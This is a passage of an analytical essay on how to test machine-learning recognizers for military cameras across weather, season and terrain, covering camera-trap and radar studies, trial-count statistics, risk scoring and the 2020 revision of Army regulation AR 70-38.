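A camera trap takes a picture when an animal's heat or movement triggers it. It stays in one place, so the background is nearly the same in every picture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network to name the animals in pictures from ten of the cameras and used an eleventh to decide when to stop training. They then compared its error rate on new pictures from the ten training cameras with its error rate on pictures from the other nine. The region and the species were the same, so if regional climate decided accuracy, the two error rates should have been about equal.

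| Input to the network | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cut out of the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled in both cases. Cropping the pictures to the animal halved the error but did not narrow the relative gap between new and familiar sites. Cropping around the vehicle in Shaya's radar experiment likewise recovered only part of the loss. Collecting more pictures at the same sites hardly helped. The network correctly named 80.6 percent of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on a quarter of the pictures, and 83.4 percent when trained on all of them. The researchers estimated that it would take 10,000 examples of a species to reach the error rate at a new site that 500 examples give at a familiar one.

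To remove the effect of season, Beery and colleagues trained on even days and tested on odd days at the familiar cameras. Splitting the data at a single date had made the task harder, because plants and animals changed. The doubling they found therefore measures the effect of place, and season would add to it. Place here includes background, lighting, camera height and camera type, since some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash. The Southwest also has hot deserts and cool mountains, so climate was not perfectly constant, and the data include no temperatures.

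Animal detection transferred to new cameras much better than species identification. A Faster R-CNN detector scored 77 percent at familiar cameras and 70 percent at new ones. When it could use the best picture in each short burst, it scored 85 and 84 percent. A program that only needs to detect vehicles may therefore need fewer test sites than one that must distinguish a fuel truck from a missile launcher.

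Researchers still use these pictures to test newer models. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photographs from the African savanna to study how a change of region affects recognition. Its savanna set contains only single animals that an automatic detector found with a confidence above 0.7. The set therefore leaves out animals the detector missed and tests only how well a model names animals that have already been found.

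Studies of military vehicle pictures provide similar evidence. In his review of earlier work on MSTAR, the radar set of ten vehicle types, Shaya describes a classifier whose accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when researchers removed the ground around the vehicles. Hiding the vehicles themselves reduced it to 27 percent, only slightly lower. Pictures with no ground are unnatural, so the fairer comparison is another study, in which researchers replaced the ground with ground from elsewhere. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent, again without any change in weather.

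### Infrared detectors in 2025 and 2026

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares YOLO detectors across public data sets and finds that the mix of training data affects performance more than the model's generation or size. Even the best combination missed over 40 percent of the drones. Misses were more frequent for very small drones, against cluttered city backgrounds, and at thermal crossover, when target and background appear equally warm. All three are scene-level factors. Thermal crossover depends on the weather, but it can happen at almost any air temperature.

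A large pretrained model doesn't remove the problem either. *WiSE-OD* (2025) takes a detector pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tunes it on infrared road scenes. It also tests mixtures of the two models, (1 − λ)·w₀ + λ·w₁, where w₀ is the parameters before fine-tuning and w₁ the parameters after. The test images include versions with simulated damage.

| Test pictures | Before adaptation (λ = 0) | Equal mixture (λ = 0.5) | After adaptation (λ = 1) |
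|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 65.5 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| Out of focus | 25.3 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| Frost | 22.0 | 38.0 | 33.9 |
| Random black and white pixels | 17.7 | 22.5 | 13.2 |
| Snow | 9.8 | 13.9 | 7.9 |

The equal mixture scored higher than the adapted detector on every row, but it still lost five sixths of its score in simulated snow. That loss is weak evidence of how it would perform in a winter test. Snow simulators usually paint white streaks over the image, using recipes written for ordinary photographs, and real snowflakes would probably look quite different to a thermal camera. Random pixels, which have nothing to do with weather, lowered scores nearly as much as the simulated snow did. Testing a detector on this simulated snow would measure how it handles a certain kind of clutter.

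Two studies come closer to military use. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) covers detecting vehicles from drones for defense and security. It converts color photographs into artificial infrared images, adds them to the training set and tests the detector on real infrared images from domains not seen in training. *YOLOatr* (2025), on detecting targets in thermal images, reports better generalization across range, viewpoint, scale, clutter and illumination, but does not list air temperature or season among these factors.

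### Comparisons that are still missing

No published test appears to sort a recognizer's results by the Army's climatic categories. The results of the studies above cannot be sorted that way afterwards, because most of the studies recorded no temperature. The Danish data come from one site in the basic category, where monthly averages ranged from −0.5 to 17 °C, a small part of the −51 to 49 °C range that the categories cover. It is therefore unknown whether a detector behaves differently in the Sahara or in Siberia for reasons other than the scene. The evidence so far comes from milder weather, where accuracy varied widely within one category and fell sharply with darkness, new ground or a change of sites.

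The targets were also mostly people, cars, drones, animals and mines. MSTAR shows military vehicles, but radar supplies its own illumination and does not measure heat, so MSTAR results can't replace a thermal test in winter. It would be useful to compare a tank on snow with its engine warm and the same tank after a night with the engine off, but neither the Danish data nor ACDC contains such a pair.

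Average precision covers all confidence thresholds, but a detector in use has one threshold, set in advance. *AegisBench* (2026), on finding people from the air in search and rescue, chooses one threshold per model and data set on undamaged images and keeps it for all 28 test conditions. Choosing a new threshold for each condition would make a detector look more robust than it would be on a mission. Likewise, a commander cannot use a fall in average precision from 0.79 to 0.49 to work out how many people a detector with a fixed threshold would miss in April.

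Separating the effect of temperature from that of sunlight might not require a new field test. *LTDv2* (2025), the latest version of the Danish data, has more than a million frames from nine months, with the temperature, humidity and solar radiation for each clip. An analyst could compare a detector's scores under cloud and in strong sun at about 12 °C, then compare its scores at 0 °C and 15 °C using only cloudy clips. If the first difference were large and the second small, sunlight would account for most of the apparent effect of temperature.

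## Can a frequency of occurrence set a test requirement for a learned recognizer?

A program office that separated the effect of sunlight from that of temperature would know which to test, but not what level to require. For equipment, the Army sets the test level at the value with a chosen frequency of occurrence, usually 1 percent. This is reasonable if stress on the item grows with the value, if an item that survives the extreme survives everything milder, and if failures in the hours beyond the extreme are acceptable.

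Suppose an item fails when the stress s(x) at the climatic value x exceeds the item's strength c. If s never decreases as x rises, and the item survives at x*, then s(x) ≤ s(x*) ≤ c for every x below x*. The item can fail only when the climatic value exceeds x*, which happens in the share p of the month's hours that planners agreed to accept. One chamber test at x* therefore limits failures for the whole month. For a learned recognizer, p sets such a limit only if the same premises hold.

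### Does stress grow with the value?

This premise holds for heat with most equipment. It is less simple for humidity, because moisture takes time to get past seals and start corrosion or mold. The highest dew point expected over decades is only about 2 °C above the 1-percent value of 31 °C, and the Department of Defense judges that this peak may do less harm than a slightly lower dew point that lasts longer. For long-term humidity, the department therefore replaces its usual method with a daily cycle from Belize City, repeated for a month, with dew points between 26 and 28 °C. A test of only the brief peak could miss damage from longer exposure to lower dew points.

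Engineers can often shorten a test by making it harsher. Aldridge (2017), a reliability engineer at Raytheon Missile Systems, used a power-law model to estimate that 1,000 hours at 95 °C and 95 percent relative humidity are equivalent to about 25 years in a hot, moist climate. Aldridge also estimated that long-term tests using the worst-case daily cycles in military standards represent conditions with a natural probability of about one in a million. Such severe tests are conservative for a seal. But a recognizer does not wear out from processing images, so testing it on 1,000 hours of dense fog cannot replace testing it on the haze, snow and low sun it would encounter over 25 years.

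It is often unclear which end of the scale is harder for a recognizer. Thermal crossover, for example, can hide a target in mild weather. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, 37.7 percent of drones were missed without crossover and 65.3 percent with it, although the comparison could not fully separate crossover from other causes. In a coastal scene from *WiSARD* (2023), a set of visible and thermal images for wilderness search and rescue, a detector using only thermal images completely missed people on rocks, while one using only visible images made a confident, correct detection.

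Other factors fit the premise better. Contrast falls steadily as fog thickens, so a recognizer that finds trucks in thick fog will probably find them in thin fog. Snow on a road can behave the same way. In *SnowyLane*, two lane-detection networks had high accuracy in the flat image with little snow on the road, but their accuracy fell to about 0.05 with heavy snow. Testers have to check the premise for each factor by testing at several values. Air temperature, which defines the climatic categories, is one of the worst fits.

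Even for fog, the 1-percent value may make a poor test. If fog that thick leaves too little contrast for any recognizer, every recognizer will fail, and the results won't distinguish good recognizers from bad ones.

### Does passing the extreme cover everything milder?

This inference can fail for hardware even when stress grows with the value. *UFC 3-400-02*, a US military document with weather data for designing buildings, advises against sizing equipment for the highest or lowest humidity on record. Oversized equipment costs more and might be hard to control in ordinary conditions. A recognizer tuned for its hardest scene may likewise perform worse in ordinary ones. If engineers lower the confidence score at which it reports a truck, it finds more faint trucks in fog but may also mistake rocks and bushes for trucks on a clear day.

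A recognizer could pass at both ends of a range of conditions, such as full snow cover and bare ground, and fail in between. Suppose a detector has learned that a vehicle on snow is a dark shape of a certain size surrounded by white, and that a field consists of 1,000 truck-sized cells, each bare with probability b, independently of the others. A bare cell resembles a truck if all eight of its neighbors are white, so the expected number of lookalikes is 1,000 · b(1 − b)⁸.

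| Snow cover | Truck-like bare patches per 1,000 cells |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 95% | 33 |
| 89% | 43 |
| 75% | 25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 0% | 0 |

Bare patches in a real field cluster along ridges and roads, so the counts would differ, but they would still be zero under full snow and on bare ground. A team that tested only in those two conditions would miss this source of false alarms, even though the field passes through partial cover whenever the snow melts.

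Army measurements on a simpler device suggest the same thing. For *Thermal Variation in Vegetated or Snow-Covered Background Scenes*, Peck (1993) set up two passive infrared intrusion detectors facing each other across 50 meters of ground in Vermont. Each detector has two heat sensors with neighboring fields of view and raises an alarm when one sensor registers a rapid change that the other does not. The table leaves out alarms caused by people or animals.

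| Day in 1992 | Ground | Air temperature | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | continuous snow | −7.1 to 1.5 °C | none |
| April 10 | dead grass, new grass and bare soil | 1.0 to 13.7 °C | 3 (east detector), 90 (west detector) |
| April 30 | dead grass, new grass and bare soil | 0.2 to 18.0 °C | 7 (east detector), 58 (west detector) |
| June 23 | uniform grass | 6.0 to 20.9 °C | 7 (east detector; no figure for west) |

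Snow cannot warm above 0 °C, so its surface temperature varied little, while soil and dead grass heated and cooled quickly in the April sun. The coldest day, February 24, was the easiest for the detectors, and a test on that day alone would not have shown that milder weather could be harder. Peck's detectors compare a voltage with a threshold and do not use machine learning, and the April ground was mixed but no longer snowy. The results therefore show that mixed ground is a hard background for heat sensing, but only suggest that a learned recognizer would struggle there.

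The Nordic drone footage could supply a more direct test, because Mokayed and colleagues filmed patchy snow in low light as well as fresh snow in sunshine. However, they report only one score per detector for all conditions together. *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (Mokayed, Saini and colleagues, 2024) raises the share of cars found to 70.2 percent with a different type of detector, but it also combines all conditions in one score. A detector could average about 70 percent by finding 95 percent of the cars in one half of the test set and 45 percent in the other.

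### Are the remaining hours an acceptable loss?

The Department of Defense accepts failure in a small share of hours because designing for record weather would often be too expensive or impossible. It advises program offices to consider more extreme values if a failure to operate would threaten lives. A truck engine designed this way runs in 99 percent of the hours, and the crew knows at once when it won't start. But when a recognizer misses a vehicle, the operator sees a picture with no box in it, just as if no vehicle were there.

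A recognizer also fails within the range it supposedly passed. If it misses 30 percent of vehicles in 99 percent of the hours and all of them in the remaining 1 percent, it misses 30.7 percent overall when traffic is steady. The hours that planners excluded account for only 1 point of that, so knowing p reveals almost nothing about the total.

Frequency of occurrence also counts every hour of the month equally, although missions are not spread evenly across those hours. Suppose fog thick enough to hide a truck occurs for 7 of the month's 744 hours, always between 4 and 6 a.m. A unit that flies its drone only in those two hours flies for 62 hours a month, and 7 of them, or 11 percent, are in fog. A unit that flies only in the afternoon never meets the fog, even though the climatic record is the same for both.

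An opponent can raise the share further by choosing when to move. If 30 percent of the opponent's vehicles move during the 1 percent of hours with fog, and the recognizer misses 90 percent of vehicles in fog and 10 percent otherwise, it misses 34 percent of all vehicles. Weighting by hours would give 10.8 percent. Hardware engineers can treat the frequency of hot weather as fixed because it does not depend on how well an engine handles heat, but an opponent who learns that a recognizer fails in fog has a reason to wait for fog.

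For some conditions, a 1-percent value is uninformative. The Department of Defense calls the 1-percent value of high relative humidity in tropical heat meaningless for design because the 5-percent value is already 100 percent in many areas. Sunlight is zero for about half of all hours over a year, so its 1-percent and 40-percent lows are both zero.

### Two rare conditions at once

A recognizer often fails because of a combination, such as patchy snow in low light, so a requirement needs to state how often conditions coincide. Separate frequencies don't contain that information. If condition A occurs in a share p of the hours and condition B in a share q, the share with both lies between two limits:

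max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

Two conditions with 1-percent table entries can coincide in anywhere from 0 to 1 percent of the month's hours, which is between no hours and more than seven. The overlap is 0 when the conditions exclude each other, as the calm air of extreme cold nearly excludes blowing snow. It is 1 percent when they always occur together, as the hottest hours outdoors and the hottest hours inside a parked truck nearly do. If the conditions are independent, they coincide in 0.01 percent of the hours (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about four and a half minutes of the month.

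Analysts need simultaneous readings to find how often two conditions occur together. The Department of Defense examined seven years of such readings for heat and humidity at Abadan, where the dew point reaches 31 °C in 1 percent of the hours. Judging by the joint figures, the air reaches 46 °C in 5 to 10 percent of the hours. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.05 to 0.1 percent of the hours, and the measured share was 0.1 percent. The estimate was close here, but the separate figures alone could not have shown that it would be. Seven years of readings were also too few for the department to estimate the joint extremes of 10, 30 or 60 years.

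The same gap can go unnoticed in a test collection. The 22 Nordic videos include five levels of snow, from none to 10–15 cm, and four kinds of sky, so a checklist of single conditions would be complete. But the videos contain only six of the 20 possible combinations. All eight videos with 5 to 10 cm of fresh snow have clear skies, and all seven with minimal snow have overcast or dense cloud. If a detector did worse on minimal snow, nobody could tell from these videos whether the patchy ground or the dull light was the cause.

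### How many trials does a claim need?

A frequency says which conditions to test but not how many times. Suppose a recognizer succeeds in all of n independent trials. If its true reliability were R, the chance of such a run would be Rⁿ. When this chance is 5 percent or less, a tester can claim a reliability of at least R with 95 percent confidence, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Demonstrating R = 0.90 with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure, since 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. Demonstrating R = 0.99 takes 299. Each failure increases the number of trials required.

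| Failures in the test | Trials needed for 90% reliability | Trials needed for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Test plans that allow no failures suit hardware, which usually works. A detector that finds 70.2 percent of cars would find 29 independent ones in a row about once in 29,000 attempts. For most recognizers, the realistic goal is to estimate a miss rate with a stated uncertainty.

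The claim also applies only to the mix of conditions from which the tester drew the trials. If a condition occurs 1 percent of the time, 29 randomly chosen trials have only a 25 percent chance of including it. A tester who wants 29 trials in that condition has to draw about 2,900 at random, or about 290,000 to get 29 in which two independent 1-percent conditions occur together. Testers therefore have to seek out rare conditions or stage them.

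Counting video frames as separate trials makes a test look much larger than it is. In the Nordic footage, a picture taken from 250 meters up covers about 240 meters along its short side, and the drone flies at 13 meters a second. If it flies parallel to the short side, a parked car stays in view for about 18 seconds, or 460 frames at 25 frames a second. The car's color, the snow on its roof and the background are the same in every frame. A detector that finds the car in one frame will probably find it in the next, so the 460 frames may amount to little more than one trial.

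The table compares four collections. Its last two columns give the reliability that a run without failures would support at 95 percent confidence, counting each frame as a trial in the first column and each video as a trial in the second. The figures for the three thermal drone collections come from *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*.

| Collection | Frames | Videos | Supported, counting frames | Supported, counting videos |
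|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC (thermal, drones) | 36,600 | 8 | 99.99% | 69% |
| Nordic Vehicle Dataset (cars from the air) | 8,450 | 22 | 99.96% | 87% |
| LRDDv3 (thermal, drones) | 29,600 | 38 | 99.99% | 92% |
| CST Anti-UAV (thermal, drones) | 238,000 | 220 | 99.999% | 98.6% |

The correct value lies between those in the columns. If outcomes for two frames of the same video have a correlation ρ, then N frames in videos of m frames each are equivalent to about N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent trials. The Nordic videos average 384 frames, so the 8,450 frames are equivalent to 215 independent trials if ρ = 0.1 and 44 if ρ = 0.5.

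Counting videos can still overstate the evidence, because some collections cut one long recording into many clips. Frames can also be copies, since some thermal cameras deliver fewer than 9 pictures a second and recorders repeat them to fill a 25-frame-per-second video. LRDDv3 keeps only every sixth frame, which removes near-duplicates but adds no new scenes. Assigning each whole video to either the training set or the test set keeps a detector from being tested on scenes it has already seen, but frames within a test video are still dependent.

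Peck's alarms show how large the effect can be. On April 10, two detectors of the same model monitored the same strip for the same four and a half hours. One gave 3 false alarms and the other gave 90. On April 30, the false alarms stopped when the sky clouded over. The 93 alarms of April 10 are closer to one observation of a sunny spring day than to 93 observations of mixed ground.

### Weighting results by expected exposure

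The best argument for using frequencies comes from software testing, where an operational profile gives how often each kind of input will occur in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, including two from the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, applies the idea to learned classifiers. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how robustly the classifier labels inputs in each cell, and weights the estimates by the profile. The result is a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. The prototype was demonstrated only on simplified cases.

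In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), much the same team warns that test methods that ignore the profile are likely to waste the budget, because many of the adversarial examples they find (inputs altered to make a model fail) are unrealistic or very rare in use.

For a vehicle detector, the weighted miss rate is M = Σ wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of vehicles expected in condition i and mᵢ is the miss rate there. The numbers in the table are made up and assume 100 independent trials in each condition.

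| Condition | Expected share of vehicles | Missed in 100 trials | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60% | 10 | 6.0 points |
| Night | 25% | 30 | 7.5 points |
| Patchy snow | 12% | 40 | 4.8 points |
| Fog | 3% | 90 | 2.7 points |

The total miss rate is 21 percent, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the tester had drawn the 400 trials at random, only about 12 would have been in fog. Testing each condition equally often and applying the weights afterward gives a usable miss rate for fog and a total that reflects how often each condition occurs.

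Although fog has the highest miss rate, night contributes most to the total, so better night images would help more than better fog images. That ranking depends on the weights. If the opponent moves 30 percent of its vehicles in fog and the other shares shrink in proportion, M rises to 40 percent, of which fog contributes 27 points. A planner who doubts the weights can recompute M with others without repeating the trials.

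Writing the weights down also makes the accepted risk visible. The Joint Chiefs' choice of 20 percent for cold may be too generous, but anyone can read it and object. A collection of whatever pictures were easy to get has weights too, even if nobody chose them. If 80 percent of the pictures show clear days, clear days make up 80 percent of the average score.

This defense doesn't extend to the particular frequencies in MIL-HDBK-310. Its figures for the world's harshest areas are sensible for designing a battery for worldwide use, but they are a poor estimate of what one unit will meet. A brigade in Poland needs to know what shares of its targets will appear at night, in fog and on patchy snow. To estimate them, its planners need local weather records, mission hours and a judgment about when the opponent will move.

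## Did the 2020 revision of the Army regulation fill the gap?

In June 2020 the Army replaced the 1979 edition of AR 70-38, its regulation on designing and testing equipment for the world's climates, with an edition that also covers terrain. Terrain is part of the background in an image, so the new edition could contain some of what a brigade in Poland needs for its recognizer but the four climatic categories leave out.

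### From field studies to chambers

The Army's first climate studies covered more than weather. According to Ryerson and colleagues, the team that Paul Siple built from 1942 included foresters, biologists, soil scientists and cartographers as well as climatologists. The team put instruments on test sites and wrote climatic analog reports, which identified places with similar climates. In 1947 it also produced MIL-STD-210, a standard of climatic extremes for military equipment.

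The Air Force took over that standard in 1953 for its aircraft, and Siple's old section concentrated on ground equipment. A 1950 Army regulation had set goals only for temperature. The Army broadened its rules in 1952, but by the first AR 70-38, in 1969, it had returned to temperature and the daily cycle, which suit chamber testing. A chamber can repeat the same hot day in any season, but it has no soil, slopes or trees.

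The 1979 edition changed little, and the Army kept it for almost 41 years. Staff tried several times to broaden it, but major commands rejected each draft in review. Those commands included the Army Materiel Command and the Training and Doctrine Command, which writes requirements for new equipment. Ryerson and colleagues don't give the commands' reasons. Cost may have been one, because testing for mud or fog means going outdoors and waiting for the weather.

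### Why daily cycles were not enough

Ryerson and colleagues concluded that daily cycles do not fully describe the environment of any real place. They report that equipment had failed in recent operations because of the combined effects of the atmosphere and the terrain. For example, rain turns silt to mud but mostly drains through gravel. A table of temperature, humidity and sunlight leaves out both rain and soil, and adding rain rates would still leave out the soil.

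The paper names no item that failed and gives no number of failures, so a reader has to rely on its authors' experience. The authors also had an interest in the conclusion, because the Natural Environments Test Office at Yuma Proving Ground funded the paper and one of them was the office's retired chief.

The same office sponsored a set of world maps for the revision. In *Global Physiographic and Climatic Maps to Support Revision of Environmental Testing Guidelines*, McDonald, Bacon and colleagues (2009) explain that military guidance had concentrated on the humid, temperate parts of Europe since the Second World War. It treated other regions as extremes and described them mostly by their highest and lowest temperatures and their daily cycles. They thought this neglected seasons, patterns of rain and snow, vegetation and, perhaps most importantly, terrain. Because one office paid for both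 works, they are not independent opinions. The criticism is still sound for a learned recognizer, since season and vegetation change the image even when they don't harm the camera.

### The 2008 draft

The revision based its geography on Robert Bailey's map of ecological regions. Doe, Bailey and colleagues presented the military version of the map in *Natural Environments for Testing and Training* at a 2006 Army conference. The Army had forces in more than 120 countries but tested its equipment mostly in the United States, and the researchers wanted to show which foreign areas its American installations resemble.

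Ryerson's group completed a draft regulation in December 2008. It divides the world into four regions (polar, humid temperate, humid tropical and dry) and subdivides these into 19 operating environments, such as tundra, subarctic and rainforest. Fifteen of the 19 closely follow Bailey's divisions. The group added the other four (mountains, coasts, hot-humid coastal deserts and the sea) because they are especially hard on equipment.

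A climatic category depends only on temperature in the worst month, whereas an operating environment depends on temperature and moisture through the year. The boundaries of operating environments tend to follow natural vegetation, partly because Wladimir Köppen, whose climate classification underlies the scheme, had few long weather records and used plants as a stand-in for climate. This link to vegetation is useful for a recognizer because plants, unlike annual averages, are visible in images.

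The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center compared the new scheme with the old one in 2009. The old cold and severe-cold categories together cover nearly the same area as the new polar region, but they also include steppes and dry steppes in south-central Asia, which the new scheme places outside that region. A spruce forest in Alaska and a treeless steppe in Asia, both in the cold category, therefore belong to different operating environments. This separation is an improvement for a detector that has to pick out trucks against trees or grass.

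The draft lists 22 environmental factors, of which 12 are atmospheric, eight concern terrain and two are biological. MIL-HDBK-310 happens to have 22 elements too, but the draft's list includes fog, mud, surface water, snow on the ground and dense vegetation, which the handbook's list does not. For each operating environment, a table gives values. These are some of the entries for tundra:

| Factor | Entry for tundra |
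|---|---|
| Low temperature (5-percent extreme) | −53 °C |
| High temperature (5-percent extreme) | 29 °C |
| Fog, ice fog or whiteout | 32 days a year on average |
| Average visibility | 13 miles (21 km) |
| Snow cover | persistent |
| Surface water | half the area in summer |
| Potential for dust | low on 50% of the area, moderate on 31%, very low on 19% |
| Vegetation | grass, sedges and brush |

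This is more useful to a recognizer's developers than a daily cycle, because they can tell from it that they need pictures of snow, wet grassland and fog, but not forest.

The numbers for tundra are harder to use because they don't show on how many days a truck would be hidden. At the average visibility of 21 km, a black truck 1 km away keeps 83 percent of its contrast against the sky, which suggests that tundra is easy. But the average would also be 21 km if visibility were 300 m on the 32 days of fog or whiteout and 23 km on all the others, and then no camera could record the truck at 1 km on those 32 days. The entry also counts fog and whiteout together, although a dark truck disappears in fog and usually stays visible in a whiteout under cloud.

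The figure of 32 foggy days a year does help with planning a field test. Those days make up about 9 percent of the year, so if they fell at random, a two-week test would have a 28 percent chance of including none of them (0.912¹⁴ = 0.28). The real chance is higher because foggy days tend to cluster. Ryerson and colleagues recommend laboratory tests for extremes that a short outdoor test misses. That works for cold, since a chamber can reach −53 °C, but a recognizer whose field test had no fog still needs images of fog.

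### Scoring the risk

The draft also gives program offices a way to decide which factors deserve a test. For each of the four regions, it rates the likelihood of a factor from 1 (not likely to occur) to 5 (near certain to occur at an extreme value for long periods). For each class of equipment, it rates vulnerability to that factor on a similar five-step scale, often from the record of similar equipment. The risk score is

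risk = likelihood × vulnerability

A score of 20 or more means a high probability of problems, 12 to 19 a medium one and 11 or less a low one.

Ryerson and colleagues use small arms and automatic weapons as an example, rating their vulnerability 1 for fog and 4 for dust. They multiply vulnerability by likelihood to get a score. Fog has a likelihood of 3 in the polar region, so it scores 3. Dust has a likelihood of 5 in dry regions, so it scores 20. They print a score of 8 for mud and for surface water in both the polar and dry regions, although the ratings multiply to 10. The risk is low either way.

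The draft's example does not cover cameras or software. The next table uses the example's likelihoods and assumes, for illustration, that a camera-based recognizer has a vulnerability of 5, the highest, to everything that changes the camera's image.

| Factor | Polar | Humid temperate | Dry | Humid tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, ice fog and whiteout | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Dust | 10 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
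| Snowfall, freezing rain and hail | 25 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium to heavy rain | 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Snow or ice on the ground | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Dense vegetation | 15 | 15 | 5 | 25 |

The scores give an office buying a recognizer a sensible first list of conditions to test. For polar use, the list would start with snow in the air and on the ground, and for desert use, with dust. Under the old categories, both lists would have started with temperature.

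The risk score for fog is too low. Fog's likelihood is 3 at most in any region, so its score can't exceed 15, and no item could have a high risk from fog, even one that fails completely in it. For Poland, which is in the humid temperate region, the score for snow on the ground can't exceed 15 either. Ryerson and colleagues warn that several medium risks together can amount to a high one, but their paper has no rule for combining them, so fog over patchy snow would get two separate scores of at most 15.

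Multiplying the ratings can also hide large differences, because they are ranks, not measured rates. Suppose fog covers 9 percent of days and makes the recognizer miss 90 percent of vehicles, while snow lies on 70 percent of days and makes it miss 30 percent. Both score 15 if fog is rated 3 for likelihood and 5 for vulnerability, and snow 5 and 3. But if vehicles are spread evenly over the year, the recognizer misses about 8 percent of all vehicles because of fog and 21 percent because of snow.

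Vulnerability is the weakest part of the score for software. One rating can serve a whole class of rifles for years because a rifle's sensitivity to mud depends on its design, whereas a recognizer's sensitivity to fog depends on its training pictures. In the Swiss driving study by Sakaridis and colleagues, training on foggy pictures instead of clear ones raised a network's score in fog by half. If such retraining lowered the vulnerability rating from 5 to 3, the polar score for fog would fall from 15 to 9, from medium to low, with the same camera and climate, so an office would have to rate each version of the model separately.

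A recognizer can also be vulnerable to the absence of a factor. The people detectors at the Danish harbor were trained on February images and did worse in spring and summer. A vehicle detector trained only on snowy scenes might be rated as having low vulnerability to snow and still fail on bare ground, which has no row in the draft.

### What the Army published in 2020

The new edition came out on June 26, 2020, eleven and a half years after the draft. Its title replaces "extreme climatic conditions" with "worldwide use". In the purpose statement, the Army describes a global operational environment framework and operational environment analogs, defined by climate and terrain, for comparing areas of the world by how equipment performs in them. The Army therefore kept the draft's main idea, which resembles the analog reports that Siple's team wrote in the 1940s but adds terrain.

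It is less certain how many of the draft's details survived. The purpose statement does not mention four regions, 19 environments, 22 factors or a risk score. It also omits the hot, basic, cold and severe-cold categories, as well as sensors, software and artificial intelligence. One paragraph is weak evidence about a 61-page regulation, and the tables could include the old categories or a class of equipment for cameras. But the stated aims of durability, operating cost and performance over the long service life of Army equipment fit a regulation about hardware.

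A camera with a recognizer still falls under the regulation. According to the Army's summary of the edition, the rules apply to all items developed for Army use unless otherwise stated. They also apply to items another service develops to meet an Army requirement if the Army approves the requirement, controls the budget and is the user. A program office therefore has to consider the natural environment for the camera, whether or not the regulation mentions software. But the office would have to decide on its own that "performance" includes the share of trucks the recognizer finds.

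The four categories remained in use elsewhere. MIL-STD-810H Change 1, from May 2022, still lists the 1979 edition of AR 70-38 among its sources, almost two years after the Army replaced that edition. The test standard therefore has the hot-dry and basic-hot cycles, while the revised regulation has analogs. A contract that cites "AR 70-38" without a date could refer to either edition.

In July 2026, a commercial standards catalog listed the 2020 edition as active and most current and showed no later one. But it gives the same label to two 1979 Army editions, dated August 1 and September 15, so this is poor evidence that the Army has made no change since 2020. A buyer who trusts the label could end up with a superseded regulation.

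### Variation within a region

The draft's risk score uses the four large regions, not the 19 environments. This matters most in the dry region, which contains both the Sahara and the steppes of Central Asia. The draft rates snow on the ground there as 1, not likely to occur, but the Cold Regions Test Center lists temperate steppes and temperate deserts as seasonally cold, with snow cover and frozen soil in winter. A recognizer for the Kazakh steppe would get a low score of 5 for snow, even though it might have to work in snow every January. The draft also rates fog as 1 in the dry region, although the coastal deserts of Namibia and Chile are known for it.

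Scoring each of the 19 environments separately would solve the problem for the steppe, but it would not account for variation within an environment. The subarctic environment runs from conifer forest in the south to the northern limit of trees, and the Cold Regions Test Center describes its snow cover as "persistent to intermittent". The center nevertheless describes analog sites as accurate representations of other areas in the same environment. That may be close enough for frozen soil or engine starting, but there is reason to doubt it for recognition. In the camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues, error more than doubled at new sites within one region.

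The analogs also match only natural conditions, since none of the 22 factors covers buildings, roads or fences. A test range in Alaska could have the same spruce and snow as a district in Siberia but none of its villages. Fang and colleagues named such differences among the causes of distribution shift.

The Army also can't test in every environment at its own centers. The centers that Ryerson and colleagues list represent only four of the 19: subarctic, hot desert, subtropical and rainforest. Tundra is not among them. Aberdeen, the subtropical site, is in the same large region as Poland, but Poland isn't subtropical. Tests for that brigade would need another site. The world maps by McDonald and colleagues don't help in choosing it, because they are recommended only for a general overview, not for detailed work on one place or for setting the extremes of factors such as temperature. McDonald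 and colleagues planned to study individual analog sites in finer detail later.

### The hour and the target

The tundra table lacks the hourly solar radiation values in the old daily cycles, which at least let a reader tell day from night. Ryerson and colleagues count solar radiation among the atmospheric factors, but the table has no entry for it, and its other values are annual figures or general descriptions. On the Arctic coast of Alaska, the sun stays below the horizon for about two months in winter and above it for nearly three in summer. An ordinary camera there needs separate tests for darkness and for constant daylight, but the table covers neither condition.

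The Cold Regions Test Center did better in its overview of the polar environments. It includes the amount of light in the coldest month, which it describes as very limited on ice caps and tundra and limited in the subarctic. For a thermal camera, though, the description would also need to give the hour, because the contrast between a parked truck and sunlit ground can reverse twice a day.

The 2020 revision leaves out the target, which is reasonable for most equipment, since mud jams a rifle whatever it is aimed at. But a recognizer's result depends on whether a truck is green or white, has its engine running, is in the open or under a net, and is 200 m or 2 km away. None of these is a natural environmental factor, so adding more terrain and weather factors wouldn't cover them.

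The purpose statement of the 2020 edition refers to the operation mode summary/mission profile, which describes how soldiers will use an item and for how long. A program office could record the hour and the target in this document. The Army requires offices to consider the natural environment when they write it. For a recognizer, the office would also have to enter the hours of operation, the expected vehicles and the distances, which it would have to get from the unit that will use the camera.

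## How could test coverage be specified, and where would the climatic categories fit?

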